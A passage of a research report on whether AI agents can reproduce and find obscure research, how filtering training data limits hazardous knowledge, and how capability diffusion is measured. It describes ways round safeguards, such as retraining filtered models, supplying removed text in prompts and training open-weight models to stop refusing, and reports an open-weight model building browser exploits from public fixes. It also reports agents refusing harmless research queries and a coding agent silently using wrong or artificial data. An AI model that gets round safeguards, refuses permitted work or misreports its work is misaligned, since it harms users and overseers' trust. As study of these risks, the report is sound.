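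Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the improvement on average. Pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the changes to the program, helped OpenAI's o3-mini much more than a description written like a short research paper. The model recovered about 40% with the pseudocode, but only 12% to 25% with the description, depending on how the researchers organised its search. Its best score, 46%, came from combining all the hints.

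Both sets of results come from models that are now far out of date. A newer paper, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever the authors had released.

| What the authors released | Share of 687 papers checked | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
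| Code and data, without weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code, though the data is public | 13% | 15% |

Code seems to help, but the papers without it may be harder for other reasons. The rates probably understate what the best agents can do, since none of the four agents ran on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and each tried each paper only once. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have almost mastered an older test in which the agent only has to rerun working code.

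The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, a check that an experienced engineer makes out of habit. Agents rarely failed because they ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average.

Training can teach some of these habits. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each task hid one results figure and gave the agent one hour on a seventh of a powerful chip to reproduce it. They then trained Faraday, an agent based on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday decides which experiments to run and leaves the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model. The remaining 68 tasks came from scientific fields Faraday had not trained on. It beat both GPT-5.5 working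 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of them, and its average score was 6% better than Claude's.

That is a small lead, and it depends on an automatic judge. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts on tasks where two versions of the judge disagreed. The correlation was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30. Every agent also did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models' training data contains less about those papers. A forgotten thesis would have the same disadvantage, even if it were old.

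An agent given code and data may be able to improve on the original work. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, try to improve eleven published algorithms. It reported improving all eleven, each within a working day, and making one bioinformatics program typically 10.5 times faster. But Suwannik did not check the results independently. In one case the original simulator was proprietary, so Claude Code wrote a simpler substitute and compared its results with the original paper's. It also sometimes used the wrong data files or artificial data without saying so, and a person had to notice.

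Original research still seems to be much harder for AI agents than engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave leading agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the papers' authors. Two papers are a very small sample. Still, GPT-3's imitators were held back by missing expertise, much of it in engineering, and a reader who already has a promising method needs engineering more than new ideas.

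### Whether computing costs make documents harmless

If computing power is the main obstacle, publishing might seem to do little harm, because most readers can't afford to use what they find. This argument is strongest for the largest models. A student who finds a complete recipe for a model at the threshold in California's law, 10^26 operations, still can't train it. That threshold is a thousand times Cottier's minimum for a GPT-3-like model.

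Companies with enough computers can train large models themselves, and written knowledge reduces the amount of computing they need. Cottier estimates that DeepMind's published findings on how to balance a model's size against its training data cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. He also estimates that publishing all the training settings saves an imitator about 8% of the total computing cost, or roughly $4 million on a project as expensive as GPT-3.

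The barrier also gets lower over time. Cottier estimates that the total computing cost fell about eightfold between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and documents that are already public stay public as the cost falls. Cottier adds that controlling the spread of ideas will matter more if computing becomes less of an obstacle.

For changes to an open-weight model, the argument is much weaker, because the developer has already paid for the training. Falck and colleagues made Faraday with a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Take a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which contains 25 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one with 5,000 rows and r columns and the other with r rows and 5,000 columns. The number of weights to train is

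r × (5,000 + 5,000)

With r = 128, the value used for Faraday, that is 1.28 million, or about 5% of the original matrix. Many projects use a much smaller r.

Faraday was still a substantial project. It learned by trial and error over at least 461 training steps, with 80 attempts of up to an hour in each. Those 461 steps required about 37,000 attempts. Each attempt used a seventh of a chip, so the experiments took at most about 5,300 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a slightly older chip, they would have cost less than $11,000. Running the models that wrote the code and judged the results probably cost more. Training on a fixed set of examples, as the maker of GPT4chan did, needs no such trials and can cost far less.

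Using a finished model is cheaper still. In 2022 Cottier estimated that, after three months of preparation, one strong computer science graduate could run the open-weight model BLOOM for a day and generate 150 million words for $240. Reproducing research can be just as cheap. Salunkhe and colleagues limited their 100 papers to results that needed no more than 96 chip-hours, or $192 at their price, but the agents trying to reproduce them failed most of the time.

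When computing is this cheap, people still need suitable training examples, a reliable test of whether the model is improving, and enough experience to notice when it isn't. For some hazardous tasks, they would also need materials or equipment that no model can provide. A document can supply the examples and the test, and sometimes a little of the experience, so it can help someone adapting a small open-weight model more than someone who would need a data centre to apply what the document describes.

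## How AI systems find and absorb obscure documents

The contents of an obscure thesis can reach an AI system's user in two ways. The developer may have included the thesis in the model's training data, in which case the model has only what training retained in its weights. Or an agent may search for the thesis while working on a request and read it. The model then has the full text, so it can use details that training would almost certainly have lost.

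### What training collections contain

Leading companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, so outsiders know most about the open collections. The Pile, which EleutherAI released in 2020, combines 22 mostly English sources, including preprints from arXiv. C4, which Google made from a web crawl, keeps only English pages, so it would have left out Linnainmaa's Finnish-language thesis even if someone had put the text online.

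Most theses are PDFs, but the text in early training datasets came mainly from ordinary web pages. In 2025 Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a dataset of text from hundreds of millions of PDFs that web crawlers had found. A thesis in an open repository is therefore more likely to enter some model's training data than it was in 2020, but nobody seems to have counted how many theses do.

### Why one document is seldom enough

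A model can train on a document and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much repetition matters. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. If the question was which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

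People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice on C4, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with only a few, the model did badly both times, so including those documents had made little difference.

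The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 matching documents that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

Newer and larger models remember more, but rare subjects are still a weakness. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without letting them search. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Among 16 models with up to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed this formula:

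score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of about 0.81 for climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.35 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, so a model's actual score can be well above or below the prediction.

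The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. This estimate is weak evidence because it applies their formula to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they fitted it to. The difference between the two topics is better evidence because they measured it directly.

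The median paper that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even 806 is far more than a typical thesis receives. The test exaggerates this bias toward highly cited papers, though, because a model limited to naming ten works on climate change will probably list famous ones, even if it could answer direct questions about an obscure one.

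Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four researchers tested its accuracy without him, and among 288 references that people also checked, it never accepted an invented one as real. A broader review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), also concludes that models have kept failing on rare and specialised knowledge as they have grown.

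The discussion so far concerns facts and references. A training method is different because a model can learn it without learning where it came from. Any current model can explain backpropagation, whether or not Linnainmaa's thesis was in its training data, because thousands of textbooks and web pages explain it. But if the only description of a method is in a thesis that nobody took up, a model has probably learned very little about it.

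### Filtering hazardous material out

If repetition in the training data determines what a model knows, a developer should be able to keep it ignorant of a subject by removing the relevant documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data.

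The filter had two stages. A program first passed any document that contained fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which cleared more than 91% of the documents. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first had not cleared, including a good deal of harmless biology.

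O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

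Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

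An attack of ten thousand steps is still inexpensive. It took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, or 34 chip-hours, which cost roughly $100 or less to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the training text is harder to get than the computing time. They used an existing research dataset that, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous one might be even harder to assemble.

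The protection from filtering largely disappeared when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering worked best overall, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

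This reading test was easy because the researchers designed the questions so that a layperson with the abstract could answer them. It shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading, but it doesn't show whether a model that lacks the background knowledge could work through a difficult 200-page thesis. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool could read the document without the model's help. That objection is fair for an abstract in plain English, but weaker for a long technical text in a language the person doesn't know.

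Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, instead proposes excluding individual tokens from what the model learns. According to *DETER* (2026), a later paper on a related safeguard, this preserves more useful knowledge, works better as models grow, and tolerates some labelling mistakes if the model gets enough training. But the evidence that it works better in larger models comes from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026), and DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly 900 times larger.

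The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and only a few documents contain them, whereas it can produce abusive text without learning any particular fact.

General AI methods would be very hard to filter out of training data, even though they are knowledge. A company can remove most virology and still sell a good programming assistant, but removing machine learning would take out much of what its customers want help with. Not every developer filters for specific hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from a new language model's data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

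### Facts that no single document states

Even a perfect filter would leave documents that together imply what it removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine such clues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far known cities were from a place called only "City 50337", such as that it was 16,900 km from Sydney.

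That distance places the city on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. The city was Paris, but no training document named it or gave its distance from anywhere within 2,000 km.

The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could often also identify the country and a typical local food. Training had apparently combined the clues into knowledge the model could use, even though no single document contained the answer.

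The result is striking, but the conditions favored the model. It saw about 5,000 statements about each city, which were consistent apart from some added noise and in a form the researchers had chosen for the purpose. In another experiment, the model had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do with reasonable confidence. The models were unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could infer anything dangerous in this way.

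GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so today's models may do better still. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models could state in words the behaviour they had been trained to display. These results don't make it likely that a model will reconstruct the contents of one forgotten thesis. It could do so only if clues to those contents were plentiful in other documents, in which case the thesis was never the only source.

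### Undiscovered public knowledge

People can miss connections between documents too, even when every document is in a good library. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called these missed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". His example, in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. One group of articles reported that fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, and another reported that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's, but nobody had put the two together and proposed fish oil as a treatment.

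In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and showed that citations did not lead a reader from one group to the other. A specialist in either field could therefore follow every reference without finding the other half of the argument. In a later letter, Swanson reported that doctors in Albany had tried fish oil on 32 patients, a small test of an idea that came entirely from library research. The results suggested that fish oil might help the patients tolerate cold.

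Such connections are hard to find because there are so many possible pairs of articles. A collection of n articles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million articles make about 500 billion. Once Swanson knew which two groups to compare, he had only 25 × 34, or 850, pairs to consider. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reproduced his discovery and developed a computer-based method for finding others like it. They already knew what they were looking for, which makes the search much easier.

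*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes groups of articles that are complementary but isolated from each other. Control theory and neural network research were similarly isolated before backpropagation became popular. But a forgotten thesis can also contain a complete answer, in which case a searcher has to find only one document.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

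In October 2025, AI systems found a series of such answers in mathematics, but people at OpenAI described them so badly that the real achievement was nearly overlooked. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. He marked a problem "open" if he knew of no solution, even if someone had already solved it.

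The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney put an Erdős problem into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published paper that already dealt with it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven. Sellke wrote that the problems had been "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

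The Decoder reported that readers took this to mean GPT-5 had produced new proofs. Bloom replied that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. That criticism is unfair, because GPT-5 had given Sawhney a reference and Weil had made the search results sound like new mathematics.

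The corrected account is more relevant to obscure documents than Weil's version would have been. The ten solutions were technically public, but the person who kept the list of problems did not know they existed. A mathematician using a chatbot found them quickly and at almost no cost, which made them public in practice. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to solved status. The tools mostly helped by searching the literature, though in many cases models combined existing theorems, which is closer to what Swanson had in mind.

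People have since used models to solve problems as well as to search. Physics World reports that a user named Price solved Erdős problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model remembered an answer, found it by searching or worked it out.

The search conditions in this episode were also very favourable. Each problem had a short, exact statement that could serve as the query, and the people asking could recognise a correct solution. Someone looking for a better way to train a model has neither advantage. A list of ten successes also doesn't show how many published solutions GPT-5 searched for and missed.

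### How well research agents search

The rarity of a subject hardly matters once an agent has the right document. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. Even a simple keyword search that supplied three passages helped. The hard part for an agent is therefore finding the document, and in 2026 several groups measured how often agents succeed.

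*TaxoBench* (2026) tested how well agents could collect the literature on a topic that experts had already surveyed. The best of the original seven agents, based on OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers the experts had cited. Three newer agents found at most 25%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, a larger share of which were irrelevant.

*Inspire* (2026) comes closer to the situation of someone who has a problem and doesn't know whether a useful document exists. It took 476 computer science papers and described the problem each one solved, leaving out the solution. Agents then searched for earlier work that would help, using only literature from at least three months before the paper appeared. Each useful paper an agent finds earns credit divided by log₂(rank + 1), so lower-ranked papers earn less. The agent's score is its total credit divided by the total for a perfect ranking.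 If only one paper were useful, an agent would score 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

The best agent averaged 0.284 over its top ten results. Agents were better at finding one isolated paper than at gathering several related ones. This would help someone looking for a thesis with a complete method more than someone who, like Swanson, needs to combine two sets of articles.

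These scores probably make agents look worse than they are. The tests treat the papers that human authors cited as the right answers, but authors don't choose citations for usefulness alone. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that people cite their direct collaborators 2.5 times more often than the best automatic rankings would. An agent that finds an equally useful paper by a stranger gets no credit for it.

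In the same study, an agent read a whole paper, then followed its references and the references of those papers. It found about ten times as large a share of the relevant papers as a plain database search did. But this technique can't find documents that nobody has cited, such as most of the dissertations in Kousha and Thelwall's sample.

Every target in these tests is a paper that a later author found and cited, so the scores don't measure how likely an agent is to find a document that everyone else has overlooked. Some tests also limit what agents can search. *SAGE* (2026) uses 50,000 recent papers in each of four fields, and in the main test of *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents can search only titles and abstracts. Such an agent would miss a useful method in a thesis chapter if the abstract didn't mention it.

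### Paywalls, scans and languages

An agent may find a record of a thesis but be unable to read the full text because it is behind a paywall. The agent may then guess the missing details from the abstract or a free preview, which can mislead someone who needs the exact settings.

Many older theses exist online only as images of their pages. Unless someone has converted the images to text, a search engine can index only the catalogue record. Current models can read these images, including any formulas, but only after finding and opening the file. Conversion can also introduce small errors, and one wrong subscript in an equation may delay a reader by days.

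Foreign languages are probably less of an obstacle than they were for Linnainmaa's contemporaries. A model that can read Finnish can explain a Finnish thesis to someone who can't. But the model still has to find the thesis, and an English query won't match Finnish keywords unless the agent or the search engine translates. There is little direct evidence on how often this works. Smith and colleagues tested only English references, and they warn that their results could differ considerably for languages with little training data.

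### Invented references and refusals

Without a search tool, models often make up references. The smallest Llama model in the study by Smith and colleagues produced 215 references, of which a checker could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Larger models make up references much less often. The checker could not confirm 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 13% of those from the 405-billion-parameter version.

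Models also often cite a real paper but get the journal, year or a co-author wrong. In a catalogue sorted by author, a mistake in the name can make the document impossible to find. An agent with a search tool can check whether a reference exists before relying on it, so invented references now mainly waste time.

Developers can deliberately limit AI systems by having them refuse some queries. *ScholarCatalyst* reports that agents declined 33 to 95 of 894 queries (about 4% to 11%), depending on their design, but gives no reason. The queries concern research ideas and were presumably harmless. If so, the refusals obstructed legitimate work without improving safety.

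A company would have trouble telling which requests to refuse, because someone looking for a cheaper way to train a model asks the same question whatever they plan to do with the answer. A company can also enforce refusals only on models it runs itself. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, usually within a few hundred steps, and then connect it to an ordinary search engine.

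## How discoverability and diffusion are measured

The tests of research agents can't measure how much everyone has missed, and they stop once the agent finds the paper. Researchers who want to know whether public knowledge turns into working systems need other evidence. They can time searches by people or agents, record how long other groups take to adopt a method, ask a team to rebuild a capability from public sources alone, or compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet.

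### Timed searches

In a timed search, the organiser chooses some documents and gives each searcher a problem that one of them would solve, without naming the document. The organiser then records how long each searcher takes to find it. For example, if 10% of searchers found a thesis within an hour and 40% within a week, those figures would measure its discoverability directly.

However, the searchers know there is something to find and will keep looking after an ordinary reader would have given up. A timed search probably overstates how easily casual readers find a document, but it may understate how easily a determined group does, because such a group can search for months and write to the author's old supervisor. The organiser can also test only documents that someone has already found.

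Two teams searching the same subject independently can estimate how many documents both have missed. Suppose one team finds 24 relevant documents and the other finds 18, with 12 in common. Together they have 30. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it found half of all the relevant documents, its 18 must be half of the total:

total = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

So about 6 documents remain unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

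With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on how many documents both teams found. If they had both found 10 of the same documents instead of 12, the estimate would be 43 documents in total, with 11 unseen. With 14 in common, it would be 31 in total, with 3 unseen.

The larger problem is that both teams tend to miss the same documents. Suppose 60 relevant documents exist. Twenty are in well-indexed repositories, and each team finds 90% of them. The other 40 are scans without searchable text or are in languages that neither team reads well, and each team finds only 10% of them. On average each team finds 22 documents (18 easy ones and 4 hard ones), and they share about 17. The formula gives a total of about 29. Together the teams have found about 27, so they would conclude that only about two are missing, when the real number is about 33.

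The calculation doesn't account for documents that neither team could have found, such as paper theses in an uncatalogued box, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum, provided both teams searched the same collections. If one team searched German libraries and the other American ones, they would find few of the same documents and the formula would give far too large a total.

Two agents that run on the same model are a poor choice for the two search teams, because they are likely to try similar queries in the same search engine. A librarian and an agent would probably miss fewer of the same documents.

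Even a very large search can miss relevant sources. For *SoK*, a preprint on how well AI systems find and fix software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) used agents and ordinary search tools to collect 53,057 sources. Two AI screeners separately judged 13,982 records from one part of the search and agreed on 94% of them. That agreement is reassuring about the judgements, but it doesn't measure how many relevant records never reached the screeners.

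Other agents then searched both the collection and the web, and found no relevant source missing from the collection. But when a language model read another 20,631 sources, the researchers added 55 dated findings to a map that ended up with 128. Those sources were probably already in the collection. If so, the search had found them, but nobody had noticed what they contained. A timed search that stops when someone finds the document would have counted as a success here.

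### How long other groups take to adopt a method

Time to adoption is the delay between a method's first public account and its first use by another group. It includes every step from finding a document to making the method work, and it tracks people who wanted the method for their own reasons. Cottier measured a similar delay for a whole model, the 23 months from GPT-3 to OPT-175B.

A researcher who includes only adopted methods will greatly underestimate the delay before adoption. Suppose a study follows ten methods. Other groups adopt one after 3 months, one after 6 and one after 12. When the study ends, five others have gone 24 months without a user, and the last two have gone 8 months. The three adopted methods took 7 months on average, which suggests that public methods spread within a year, even though most of the ten haven't spread at all.

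The two recent methods are awkward. Counting them as failures is premature, but dropping them discards the fact that they went eight months without a user. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they deal with it by drawing a Kaplan–Meier curve. Each method stays in the calculation for as long as someone has been able to observe it. Nine of the ten methods get past month 3 without a user, and eight of those nine get past month 6. By month 12 the researcher is still watching six unadopted methods, and five of them get past it:

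9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6 ≈ 0.67

About a third of methods are used by someone within 24 months. The median delay is longer than the study, so the researcher knows only that it exceeds two years.

The curve can't distinguish methods that don't work from good ones that nobody has noticed or that companies use in secret.

Estimates of how quickly a capability spreads can also depend on the date of a single source. Lbath and colleagues measured how long abilities first shown by one AI system took to appear in systems open to everyone, and their table includes abilities that have not yet done so. They estimated that the ability to find software flaws with an expert's accuracy took 8.9 months to reach a system that anyone could sign up for. Leaving out the earliest source for either the start or the end of that period could change the estimate to anything from 0.2 to 9.7 months. Overlooking one blog post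 could similarly change the measured adoption time of a training method.

### Rebuilding from public sources alone

A more direct way to find out whether public documents are enough is to give them to capable people and see what they can make. An American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, did this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025) has published heavily redacted records of the experiment.

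In spring 1964 the laboratory gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates. A third joined a year later, and one of the original two left in 1966. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid all classified information.

A committee supervised the physicists, who could communicate with it only in writing. In person, an expert could have shown them by a facial expression that they were on the right track, without anyone recording it. The physicists also wrote down what they knew about the subject beforehand and any possible leaks they came across.

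The managers had expected the work to take one year, but it took about three, part-time, and ended in 1967 with a hypothetical test of a design on paper. An experienced weapons designer later told the participants that the design would have worked.

This one team's success shows that the task was possible, but it is weak evidence of how many other teams could have done it, because a team with only a 5% chance of success would still succeed in one experiment out of twenty on average. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have managed it, the designer suggested they would not. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that such a weapon could exist, which the wartime scientists had not known.

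The participants said they could have finished in much less than three years with a different kind of design, but found the harder problem more appealing. Two reviewers objected that a government might care more about speed.

A paper design also leaves out the materials, which remain the greatest barrier, and most of the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. The government still withholds the bibliography, so outsiders can't tell whether the physicists relied on well-known textbooks or needed one obscure report. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a report would most want to know that.

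In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI published a much faster experiment of this sort. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, an overview of the institute's work, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Lbath and colleagues say the model used only information that was public at the time of each release.

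The price helps show whether the knowledge was effectively public. Many people could afford a thousand dollars, though they would also need some of the skill of the researchers who set up the model.

Prior knowledge is harder to control in experiments with AI systems than it was at Livermore, because an organiser can keep a physicist away from secret papers but can't easily list everything a model was trained on. A model that seems to rebuild a method from one old thesis may be drawing on a later textbook. Using documents that appeared after the model's training ended avoids most of this problem, but excludes the old theses that are hardest for people to find.

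### A trial with an internet-only group

The experiments at Livermore and Epoch had no comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that had one. The trial tested whether AI systems give beginners more help than the internet already does with laboratory work that could be misused.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials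 from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks, public databases, preprint servers and videos. They could read forums but not post on them, and a firewall blocked AI tools. Four of the 76 participants later said they had occasionally used AI tools anyway, but excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

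The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet-only group, they estimate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

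Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the core task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, in an analysis that included people who never finished. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

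The internet-only group is more informative about what is already available. Its members had lawful access to a great deal of relevant material, up to 156 hours to use it, and a stocked laboratory they did not have to pay for, but 71 of the 76 did not complete the core tasks. Given the small sample, the success rate for people like them could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. Although the knowledge was nominally public, most beginners could not use it effectively within eight weeks.

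Availability also varied a lot within the same project. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some of the practical skill that papers leave out was therefore apparently available on video, where a survey of documents alone would have missed it.

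The trial can't show how much the public documents contributed, because both groups had them. To find out whether one thesis matters, an organiser would have to block that thesis for a random half of the participants and let the rest search for it. A firewall like the one in this trial could block it.

The participants were also beginners using models that are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist in the internet-only group might have done much better, just as the Livermore physicists got further with a library than most people would.

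### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers most often measure diffusion as the delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Recent estimates range from about four months to more than a year, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as matching.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, using an index that combines scores from many tests. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew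 to six months when the researchers required the open model to have the higher score.

Both figures may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the index omits some of them. For example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026.

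In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tests of skill at computer attacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The institute cautions that its results don't apply to other abilities, and its simulated networks had no defenders.

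A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the British finding of a four-month lag, because the closed models had improved very quickly that spring.

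Lbath and colleagues assessed AI agents by the flaws they had reported in real software without human help, rather than by test scores. They called an agent capable if most of the flaws it reported were real, and expert if its reports were correct as often as an expert's, usually about nine times in ten. Open-weight models reached the capable level 9.9 months after the first system of any kind did, and the expert level 13.7 months after the first system did.

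| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General test scores | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
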